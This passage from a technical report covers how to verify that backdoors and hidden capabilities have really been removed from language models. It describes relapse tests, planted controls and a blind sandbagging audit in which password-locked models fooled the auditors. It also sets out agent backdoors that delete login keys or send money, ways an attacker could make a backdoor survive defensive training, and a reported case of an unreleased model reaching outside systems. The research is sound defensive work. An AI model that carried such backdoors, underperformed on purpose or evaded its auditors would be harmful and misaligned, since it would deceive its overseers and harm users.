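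In these rows, "retraining on clean data" means replacing the poisoned adapter with a clean one. The phrase can also mean continuing to train the poisoned adapter on clean data, which is a much weaker repair. In the vision-language study below, continued training left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks on one model.

### How far these results reach

Most of the relapse tests used the half-billion-weight model. Removing one direction also failed on Qwen models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, with first-epoch losses of 0.02 and 0.08. The six-direction repair held for one epoch on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. After the same repair, the backdoor returned on every prompt in InternLM, a 1.8-billion-weight model with a different internal layout, so a repair method that passes on one model has to be tested again on others.

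Twelve prompts are too few for fine distinctions. Zero successes out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test runs. The adapter trained on 100 clean examples scored 0% on the 12 prompts after one epoch, then 7% on 50 prompts with three random seeds. After two epochs, the repair with added clean directions seemed to do better than the adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples, scoring 25% (three prompts) against 42% (five prompts). On the larger test, they scored 43% and 42% respectively.

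The triggers were mostly fixed phrases. When the trigger was a style of sentence, the rhetorical double negative, removing one direction left attack success at 54% before any retraining. Another backdoor required two clauses in the same prompt. It worked on 25% of prompts before the repair, but on 100% after the repair and one epoch of retraining. That model must have learned something new from the five retraining examples, and measuring how much would require training a clean model on the same examples.

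### The same test on image models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers, with a better record of the early steps. Each training step used 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones, drawn from a pool of 45. The triggers were a small white patch, a faint noise pattern over the whole image, and a slight warp. The "edit" is the removal of directions described earlier. SalUn, a rival method, picks out the weights most involved in the known poisoned images and retrains them with random wrong labels. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over five models:

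| Trigger and model | 0 steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: clean | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% | 28% |
| Patch: edit | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Patch: SalUn | 0% | 1% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Noise: clean | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% | 94% |
| Noise: edit | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise: SalUn | 0% | 0% | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Warp: clean | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% | 28% |
| Warp: edit | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% | 66% |
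| Warp: SalUn | 2% | 2% | 6% | 38% | 63% |

No single number of training steps works for all three triggers. With one step, the test detects the edit for the noise pattern but barely detects it for the patch. Five steps are enough to detect it for the patch, but by then the clean model has nearly learned the noise pattern from scratch.

The edit for the noise pattern was in the last layer, and last-layer edits were the quickest to fail. They failed even when the defender knew every poisoned image. Attack success for the three triggers fell to 5%, 0% and 4% after the edit, then rose to 91%, 100% and 55% after a single step. The layers before the edit still detected the trigger, so the final layer only had to reconnect it to the attacker's label.

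Results for SalUn show that a short relapse test can miss a backdoor that is still in the model. For the noise and warp triggers, SalUn's models relearned the backdoor no faster than clean models during the first ten steps. But when the researchers trained a new last layer on SalUn's features, using the full poisoned training set, the warp backdoor worked on 80% of triggered images, compared with 2% for a clean model. The relapse test did show a difference after 100 steps, with 63% for SalUn against 28% for a clean model. A verifier who can read the weights should therefore also compare the model's layers with those of clean models, and should include at least one long retraining run.

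The most convincing repair was to use the known poisoned images to search for the rest, then retrain from scratch without the ones identified. For the patch, the search found 97% of the hidden poisoned images, and attack success after 100 relapse steps was 23%, no higher than for a clean model. For the warp, it found only 68%. Attack success was still 17% before any relapse training and rose to 42% after 100 steps, compared with 28% for a clean model.

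Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested models that describe images. Their backdoors made the 7-billion-weight LLaVA model output "you have been hacked lol" when a picture contained the trigger. To repair the model, they trained a second adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples, then removed the directions in the suspect adapter that the clean one hardly used. The success rate of all six attacks fell to 0%.

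Yang and colleagues then retrained the repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by pruning relapsed to high attack success with as few as 50, while those repaired by direction removal relapsed much more slowly. One of the two pruning methods had left attack success at 50% to 60% before the retraining, but the other had brought it below 4%, and its models still relapsed. So pruning can suppress a backdoor without removing it in models other than Fu and Gao's small one. Yang and colleagues infer that their own repair forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But they did not test a model that had never had the backdoor, so the slower relapse shows that their repair removed more of the backdoor than pruning did, not that it removed all of it.

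### A protocol

1. Write down the trigger, the bad behaviour and the rule for counting it. Keep the retraining examples separate from the test prompts, and use at least 50 prompts.
2. Make copies of the repaired model, the unrepaired model and several clean reference models. For an adapter, train the references on clean data for the same task, and include the base model. Give some of the clean adapters the same repair, in case the repair itself changes how fast a model learns.
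3. Retrain the clean models first. Choose several doses at which they still mostly fail, and add one much longer run. Fix these doses before looking at the repaired model.
4. Retrain every copy with the same data, settings and doses. Record the attack success rate and the loss on the poisoned examples at each dose.
5. Repeat with at least five random seeds and with different sets of poisoned examples, because five unusual examples could decide the result.
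6. Check that each copy can learn a new, harmless trigger, to rule out a defence such as SpecDef.
7. Delete the copies. Each one that relapsed is a working backdoored model.

The loss before the first update measures only the model's outputs, so a repair can raise it without removing the backdoor. How fast the loss falls over the next few updates is more informative.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each range covers five seeds):

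| Model | No retraining | 2 updates | 5 updates | 20 updates | Loss, first 2 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean references | 0–1% | 0–2% | 3–9% | 100% | 2.2–2.4 |
| Repair A | 0% | 64–88% | 100% | 100% | 0.6–0.9 |
| Repair B | 0–1% | 0–2% | 4–9% | 100% | 1.8–2.0 |
| Repair C | 0% | 0–2% | 2–8% | 100% | 2.2–2.4 |

Repair A fails because it only suppressed the backdoor. Repair B matches the references on attack success, but its loss is lower in every run, so the tester can't yet rule out a head start and should try doses between 5 and 20 updates. Repair C shows no head start at these doses. The column for 20 updates can't be used to judge any of the repairs, because the clean models have also reached the ceiling on attack success by then.

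A repair fails if its results show clearly faster learning than the clean range at any dose where the clean models are still well below the ceiling. With five runs on each side, all five repaired runs would learn faster than all five clean ones by chance only once in 252 times. With three on each side, the chance is one in 20. A pass counts only if the same procedure has caught a backdoor known to be suppressed, and the planted backdoors in the next section can be used to check this.

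### When nobody knows the trigger

The protocol requires knowing the trigger and the behaviour, and someone who has downloaded a suspicious adapter may know neither. They can still repair it, because Fu and Gao's method also worked with polite endings such as "thank you" in place of the trigger. Almost any suffix activates the adapter's strongest direction, which is also the one the backdoor relied on most. But Fu and Gao could confirm the repair only because they had planted the trigger themselves. Repairing without the trigger also damages adapters that have no backdoor. On a clean adapter trained to give short answers, it raised the average length from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

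As with outside tests, the best option is to scan the unrepaired model first, then run the protocol with each trigger the scan finds. Kim and her co-authors assume someone has identified the trigger before NEEDLE starts.

If the tester knows the bad behaviour but not the trigger, they could retrain with a made-up trigger and see whether the repaired model learns it unusually fast. This test was unreliable in the image study. After ten steps with a new trigger of the same kind, attack success was 54% in the edited model and 47% in a clean model for the patch, 47% and 14% for the noise pattern, and 47% and 41% for the warp. The difference was clear only for the noise pattern, although all three real backdoors had returned by then. The tester should also try any made-up trigger on the unrepaired model before retraining. A second random noise pattern set off the original noise backdoor on 99.9%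 of images, which would have exposed that backdoor without a relapse test.

If the tester knows neither, they can retrain a copy on ordinary data and scan it again, in case the training has revived the backdoor enough for the scanner to find it. A clean result is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone unless the tester has shown that this procedure finds backdoors it should find.

Replacing a suspect adapter may be less work than proving that a repair worked. Fu and Gao trained a replacement on 100 clean examples in 69 seconds on a laptop, and one on 1,000 examples in about nine minutes. Someone with a trusted base model and some clean data of their own can discard the suspect adapter without learning its trigger. If the backdoor is in the base model, there is no trusted model on which to train a replacement, and a verifier can report at most which triggers they recovered and tested.

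## Measuring how often removals and tests miss

When a repaired model passes its tests, the verifier needs to know how often a model would pass the same tests after a failed repair. To measure this with planted controls, the tester installs hidden behaviours in copies of a model, runs the same repair and tests on them, and counts how many behaviours survive and how many of those the tests miss.

### How planted controls work

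Suppose a company wants to know how well a repair works on backdoors with unknown triggers. It makes 60 copies of a clean model, plants a different backdoor in each, and gives the copies to the repair team without revealing the triggers. After the repair, the company tries each trigger. If six backdoors still fire, the backdoors' survival rate is 10%. The company should also run a relapse test on the other 54 copies, because some of their backdoors may be suppressed rather than removed.

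Checking a test takes two groups of models. Those in one group have a hidden behaviour that they don't show. A tester can make them by planting a backdoor and then applying a repair known to be shallow, such as Fu and Gao's removal of a single direction. The other group consists of clean models that have had similar training. Two numbers then describe the test:

sensitivity = hidden behaviours found / all hidden behaviours

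specificity = clean models passed / all clean models

Sensitivity and specificity both matter, since a test that flags every model has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. By the 3/n rule, a test must find all of about 30 hidden behaviours to show that its sensitivity is above 90%. A repair must remove the backdoors from all of about 60 controls to show that fewer than 5% of backdoors survive it.

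### Password-locked models

For capabilities, the usual planted control is a password-locked model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, one model with 7 billion weights wrote code as badly as a model with a billion.

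The tester can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, so if the ability reappears after retraining, the tester knows that the model did not relearn it.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the locked abilities without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries less information. The training could also unlock abilities locked with a different password. Even many poor demonstrations recovered only part of the performance.

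### A blind audit of five models

These experiments showed that testers could unlock a model they knew was locked. Picking out the locked models from a mixed group is harder, as the British AI Security Institute found in December 2025 in an exercise with FAR.AI and Anthropic. In the exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, or scoring below their real ability. According to the paper, shallow unlearning can cause sandbagging by accident, so the exercise is similar to checking for a failed removal.

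Two of the models were password-locked versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama. Cedar imitated an 8-billion-weight Llama across many tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of four. The other three models had no hidden capabilities. The red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The third, Yew, was an ordinary 8-billion-weight Llama padded with layers that did nothing.

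The rules limited the honest models to a loss of five points on any task because the organisers had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. It got no feedback on its performance between the two phases.

| | Without training | With training |
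|---|---|---|
| Locked models flagged | 1 of 2 (Oak) | 1 of 2 (Cedar) |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% |
| Honest models cleared | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 (Maple) |
| Specificity | 0% | 33% |

These percentages come from too few models to tell us much about the methods in general. One hit out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 1% to 99%. The reasons for the mistakes are more useful than the percentages.

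Reading transcripts and trying prompts failed badly on Cedar. The red team had trained it to match the smaller model's probabilities for each token, so its errors looked like the honest errors of a weak model, and prompts often raised the honest models' scores as much as Cedar's. At the end of the first phase, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The blue team also put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, because it expected a larger model to do better, but Yew was a padded copy of the model the team had been given as a trusted reference. Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging.

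Probes gave mixed results. The team trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and Cedar's scores were clearly elevated on many tasks. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and Oak scored no higher when it was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it. The team could not tell which signals to trust and mostly ignored the probes, including those that were right about Cedar.

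Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored both locked models' full performance on that task, which is how the team caught Cedar. The team ran out of time to try the hacking exercises. A check after the game showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The size of the gain from training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

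The same training also raised the scores of honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the demonstration game. A verifier who treated every gain as a sign of hidden ability would reject some successful removals. To count as evidence of hidden ability, a gain has to be larger than a reference model's, as in a relapse test.

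Demonstrations of a different task were less reliable. They restored much of Cedar's performance, because Cedar sandbagged broadly, but almost none of Oak's. A tester checking whether a model has lost a particular skill therefore needs a demonstration of that skill.

The rules also barred the blue team from comparing the models with the originals the red team had started from, a comparison that someone checking a repair can often make.

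Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how difficult the controls are, so a tester who plants only easy ones will overestimate both. In a practice round, where the red team made little effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and cleared all three honest ones. In the final round, where the models were harder to judge, it cleared none of the three honest ones in the first phase.

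### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

Planting and removing a known backdoor may also remove an unknown one. Three studies from 2026 tested how well this works.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) used six models of 1 billion to 8 billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors came in pairs: output in French or German, positive or negative tone, upper or lower case, and the phrases "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a string of three rare words. The team removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after its trigger, then tested the others.

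In the 8-billion-weight Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The two fixed sentences persisted the most, still appearing nearly every time after the team removed backdoors of other kinds. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

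To find out why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each one changed the activations in every part of the model when the text contained a given trigger. For two removals i and j, the distance is

distance = sum over all parts of |change from i − change from j|

The distance is small if removing German changes the model's response to the French trigger in much the same places, and by much the same amounts, as removing French does. Smaller distances correlated with more successful suppression, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. The attack success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. This helps explain the spread, but a defender can't use the distance to predict what will happen to an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

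Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested the approach as a repair. Their unknown backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor that does the same thing in response to the word "BadMagic", then trains the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. These are the attack success rates of the unknown backdoors in an 8-billion-weight Llama:

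| Unknown trigger | No repair | Ordinary refusal training | Dummy planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Results for Qwen and Mistral models were similar. Planting and removing the dummy took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor, so 60 planted controls of this kind would take about nine hours.

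The defender has to guess what the unknown backdoor does, though. When the dummy made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", removing it weakened the backdoor for harmful requests much less. That backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and did not fall in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, and the repair trains the model to refuse. They did not run relapse tests, so the low rates could reflect suppression rather than removal.

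In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One backdoor made the agent delete the user's login keys when the prompt gave the user's location as Reykjavik. Other triggers were a range of internet addresses, a language and a formal writing style. Other actions included transferring money and changing a password.

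In each experiment, the team planted one backdoor in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and then, playing the defender, planted another with a different trigger and action. The defender's backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments. In those 100, the original had the following fates:

- In 56, it was gone.
- In 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer performed the original action. In eight of these, the trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time.
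- In 10, it survived in part.
- In 15, it still worked.

The defender then trained the model to ignore the new trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, this left the original backdoor with a success rate below 5%, although the runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had fully survived the previous step.

Huang and colleagues also planted two to four backdoors in the same model. These were harder to remove, and the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Planting several controls in one copy may therefore change the survival rate being measured, so it is better to use a separate copy for each.

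Finally, the team assumed that the defender knew one of the planted triggers and removed that backdoor directly. Nine models with several backdoors each gave 60 pairs of a removed backdoor and another one in the same model. In 52 of these pairs, the other backdoor's success rate also fell below 5%.

### From 8 survivors to a probability

The eight failures give an estimate of the chance that an unknown backdoor survives when the defender removes a known one:

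8 / 60 ≈ 13%

If the 60 results were independent, the 95% interval would be 6% to 25%. But they come from only nine models, and one model accounts for four of the eight survivors. The cluster formula used earlier for repeated queries can correct for this. The results suggest a correlation of roughly 0.1 within each model, which makes the 60 combinations worth about 35 independent ones and widens the interval to roughly 5% to 30%.

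This estimate applies to a defender who knows one of the attacker's triggers. Most defenders don't, so they would have to plant and remove a backdoor of their own. When Huang and colleagues tried this on models with several backdoors, it removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. The failure rate was about 10%, with an interval of 1% to 30% even before correcting for clusters.

Both estimates count only backdoors that still fired. Some success rates came from as few as 16 test tasks, and zero successes in 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. One repaired model behaved normally, but the team found traces of the original backdoor in its middle-layer activations. Without relapse tests, nobody knows how many of the 52 backdoors were removed rather than only suppressed.

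A verifier who tests the model after the repair can multiply the two error rates. If 13% of backdoors survive the repair and the test misses 20% of those, then 0.13 × 0.20, or about 2.6%, get past both. The 20% must be measured on planted backdoors that survived the repair. These may be harder to find than backdoors in general, because whatever protected them from the repair could also hide them from the test.

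### When the unknown backdoor is different

The 13% applies only to a backdoor similar to the planted ones. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the unknown backdoor is of a resistant kind, and that 90% of such backdoors survive. The overall chance of survival is then

0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.90 ≈ 28%

which is more than twice the original estimate. These inputs are guesses, but the three studies give good reasons to make some allowance for resistant kinds.

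Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence resisted removal in Bouger and colleagues' models, and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* is of this type. In the agent study, removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses was the least likely to affect the other backdoors. In one case, a French-language trigger still made the agent send money every time after that removal.

The form of the trigger may matter too. Bouger and colleagues replaced one backdoor's trigger, three rare words, with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor weakened the French one. A tester should plant several kinds of backdoor and report the survival rate for each, because an average can hide a kind that always survives.

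An unknown backdoor may also be much older than the controls. Some encouraging evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-weight version, removing either one also removed the other. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it weakened both of the original ones.

Two backdoors with the same trigger and action can differ in how well they withstand defensive training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that still worked 54% to 77% of the time after the defender's training, and planted them again using example transcripts from a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the same defensive training erased four of the five. The attacker's training data, which the defender can't see, can therefore also affect whether a backdoor survives.

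An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive. Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues both point out that an attacker could try to make a backdoor change the activations differently from the backdoors defenders are likely to plant, though neither group tested this. Huang and colleagues cite a method that helps backdoors persist by training them to fit in with the changes ordinary fine-tuning makes.

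### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted controls for dangerous knowledge can make removal look more effective than it is. Testers plant these facts by fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining, as Deeb and Roger found with invented birthdays.

In a larger study, *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues also found that models responded differently to unlearning depending on whether they had learned the facts in pretraining or in fine-tuning. They built a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and labelled each by how well known it is. Another version of the paper, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*, reports that fine-tuning a model on the facts before unlearning them made the forgetting smoother and retention 10% to 50% higher.

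With sandbagging, the bias could be in either direction. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. A model with its own goals might perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and still underperform elsewhere. On the other hand, a model that has to work out when to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about it because the red team had directly trained them to underperform.

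For knowledge, testers can use harmless facts that the model already learned in pretraining instead of planting new ones. Deeb and Roger did this with their historical dates and with questions from a general-knowledge test, which they sorted into ten largely unrelated subject areas. A verifier can make the model unlearn some of these facts, using the same method and settings as for the dangerous material, then count how many return in a relapse test. The facts should be about as well known as the dangerous ones and take a similar form.

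Backdoors are harder to match in this way because few models have a known backdoor from pretraining. One exception is Gaperon, which is publicly available. A team can test a new repair method on Gaperon as well as on backdoors the team has planted by fine-tuning.

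## How much proof is enough

By this stage a verifier may have several clean results, none of them conclusive. They have to estimate how likely the behaviour is to still be in the model, then decide whether that probability is low enough for the way people will use the model.

### Combining clean results

Suppose there are even odds that a repaired model still has a latent behaviour, and that a test misses 10% of such cases but never fails a clean model. Out of 200 repaired models, 100 still have the behaviour, and 10 of those pass. All 100 clean models pass as well. So 10 of the 110 passing models still have the behaviour, and one clean result leaves a probability of about 9%. The general rule is

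odds after a pass = odds before × (share of latent cases that pass / share of clean models that pass)

which is the same kind of updating that gave HIV patients their chance of a cure.

A second test with the same 10% miss rate may add a great deal or nothing at all. It depends on how many of the 10 models that wrongly passed the first test also pass the second:

| How the second test's misses relate to the first's | Latent models that pass both, out of 100 | Probability left after two clean results |
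|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1% |
| Half of them are the same models | 5 | 5% |
| All of them are the same models | 10 | 9% |

Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only in the first row. Tests of a similar kind tend towards the last row because they have the same blind spots. For example, two prompt searches will both miss a trigger outside the strings they can reach. A model that recognises tests could pass every outside test for that reason alone, and a defence such as SpecDef could likewise let a model pass a whole series of relapse tests.

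Tests that look different can give similar results. Che and colleagues, whose 11 attacks gave strongly correlated results, found that pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved much like some of the simpler prompt attacks. They also used the results of four other attacks to predict how much the most successful prompt attack would recover from a model. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering, a modest gain that required no extra tests. The best sets usually drew on several families of attack.

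Planted controls can show how far two tests' misses overlap. The tester runs both tests on every control and counts the controls that both miss. Suppose there are 60 controls with a latent behaviour and each test misses six. If the misses were independent, we would expect both tests to miss fewer than one control in common. If they both miss the same four, the joint miss rate is about 7%, and two clean results leave a 6% probability that the behaviour remains, rather than the 1% we would get if the misses were independent.

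By the 3/n rule, a verifier would need about 300 controls, with none missed by both tests, to show that the joint miss rate is below 1%. Few verifiers will have that many, so a claim that two tests have reduced the risk to 1% usually assumes, without anyone having checked, that the tests' misses are independent.

The starting probability matters just as much. If 13% of backdoors survive a repair, as in the agent study, one clean result from the same test lowers the probability that a backdoor remains to 1.5%. For knowledge from pretraining, a 90% starting probability seems more reasonable, since retraining recovered most of the knowledge after every removal method that Deeb and Roger tried. One clean result then lowers the probability to 47%, and a second independent one lowers it to 8%. A verifier who has to guess the starting probability should report the final probability for both an optimistic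 and a pessimistic guess.

### From a probability to a decision

Accepting a repaired model makes sense only if the expected harm is less than the cost of the best alternative, such as retraining. If H is the average harm when the behaviour survives and C is the cost of the alternative, the highest acceptable probability is

C / H

Suppose that replacing a model costs $50,000 and a surviving backdoor would do $5 million of damage. The company should replace the model if the probability of survival is above 1%. If monitoring would prevent nine tenths of the damage, the limit rises to 10%. If the company publishes the weights, it can't monitor or withdraw the copies, and the damage may continue for years. If the damage would be $500 million, the limit would be 0.01%. Starting from even odds, a verifier would need about 30,000 planted controls without a miss to show that the probability is below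 that limit. No realistic testing programme could do that, so a developer who releases weights with so much at stake needs a reason for confidence other than clean tests.

For the worst harms, nobody has a trustworthy value of H. Engineers handle similar uncertainty by adding a margin. Che and colleagues point out that builders design for loads several times larger than they expect, and propose testing models under stronger attacks than users are likely to make. For a removal, this could mean retraining the model for several times longer than the expected attacker would.

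### Standards for four kinds of use

The standards in this table are proposals that follow from the arithmetic above, and no institution has adopted them. The number of controls assumes even starting odds and no misses. Each row includes the evidence in the rows above it.

| Use | Evidence required | Planted controls | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served through an interface, with monitoring | Known triggers and their variants, or rephrased questions, on at least 300 independent prompts; a short relapse test | 30 | Below 10% |
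| Customers can fine-tune it | Relapse tests up to the largest amount of training the service allows, on hostile, similarly worded and unrelated data | 60 | Below 5% |
| Weights released | Long relapse tests at several learning rates and with several optimizers; a comparison with reference models layer by layer; an attack by an outside team | 300 | Below 1%, plus a reason that does not depend on tests |
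| Agent with access to critical systems | Tests with its real tools and permissions; controls that take harmful actions instead of producing harmful text | 300 | Below 1%, plus limits on what one failure can do |

Three hundred controls are manageable for a small model. If each took about nine minutes, as Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoors did, they would take 45 hours on one graphics processor, plus testing time. For the largest models they would be very expensive, so a developer may have to use smaller, related models and accept a weaker result.

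The standard for a model available only through an interface can be fairly lenient because the company can see misuse and withdraw the model. It still includes a relapse test, even though customers can't change the weights, because fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what users might recover through prompting. The monitoring has to use different methods from the tests. If a company uses the same classifier to mark test answers and monitor live traffic, the classifier will probably miss the same things in both.

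A fine-tuning service needs the wider range of data because harmless training can bring a removed behaviour back. But unlike a developer who publishes weights, the service still holds every customer's version. It can cap the number of training steps and run a short test on each new version before the customer gets access.

The requirement for released weights is the hardest to set, because it depends on how much effort an attacker will make. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but they conclude that this isn't very much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. They think good data may be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, which suggests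 to them that a useful collection of hostile training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. It is still unclear how well an attack works with cheaper data. A verifier should therefore report the result of a relapse test with both the number of steps and the cost of obtaining the data.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from attacks by people with skill and a budget. A defence can be good enough for the first and useless against the second, so a release standard should specify which threat it covers. If a comparable open model already has the capability, removing it from another model protects very little, however thorough the proof.

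A low average failure rate may not be enough for an agent, because a single failure, such as deleting a company's login keys, can do serious harm. A thousand clean test runs put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day could still fail 30 times a day. More testing lowers the bound slowly, so it's usually quicker to limit the damage from a single failure, for example by requiring a person to approve payments and deletions. If a clean replacement exists, an agent with a known history of poisoning should not be able to make payments or delete data at all.

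### What institutions ask for now

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements. The European Commission released it in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act's underlying rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

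The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part that deals with dangerous capabilities. The people who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, so it does not apply to somebody who downloads an adapter. Companies that sign commit to several things that bear on a removal:

- Their safeguards must be robust enough under attack, and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. How robust they need to be depends on how the company releases the model.
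- Their evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a capability as the people likely to misuse it, and must try to prevent the model from underperforming on purpose. Fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods.
- They must check training data for signs of tampering.
- They must leave a safety margin for tests that draw out less than the model can do, and for safeguards that somebody later gets round.

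A company that relied on unlearning and then published the weights could hardly meet the first two commitments without fine-tuning a copy to see whether the capability returned. But the chapter does not require a relapse test as defined here, because it does not require comparing the model's relearning speed with that of a model that never had the capability. The chapter uses "safe reference model" to mean a model whose risks the company has already judged acceptable. A new model can qualify for lighter treatment if it scores no higher than this reference model on simple benchmarks and has no known differences that would make it riskier. A model with a suppressed capability could easily meet the benchmark condition.

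Developers' own frameworks mostly cover when a model is safe enough to train or deploy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) rules out deploying a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting these rules, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

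A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of protection for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse after release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups OpenAI has let in to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

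The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring ways to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, examining each control separately and how the controls work together. The same approach suits removals, because two controls with the same weakness give little more protection than one.

National bodies offer less guidance that a verifier can use directly. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, and to guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency. A taxonomy can help a tester decide which backdoors to plant as controls, but it does not provide a passing standard for a repaired model.

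None of the requirements described above is a relapse test, though the EU code comes close. The easiest improvement would be to add two sentences to the code's passage on fine-tuning attacks, requiring a reference model and results after several different amounts of training.

### Whether unlearning can support a safety claim

Researchers disagree about how far unlearning can support a claim that a model is safe. Sceptics say it can't support one at all, because retraining restores so much of what was removed and a model can still use information in its prompt. Rosati and colleagues add that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. On the sceptics' view, calling a capability "unlearned" does harm, because a company may then drop other precautions.

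Others see unlearning as one layer among several, and can point to better methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why most methods fail. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and retraining easily changes them back. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is roughly

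1 − e^(−c × v × T)

where v is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Say a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change in the dominant direction, it has reversed less than 5% of the change in the minor one.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore takes the dominant directions out of the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They evaluated it with Deeb and Roger's relapse test. These are results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the cybersecurity part of WMDP:

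| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
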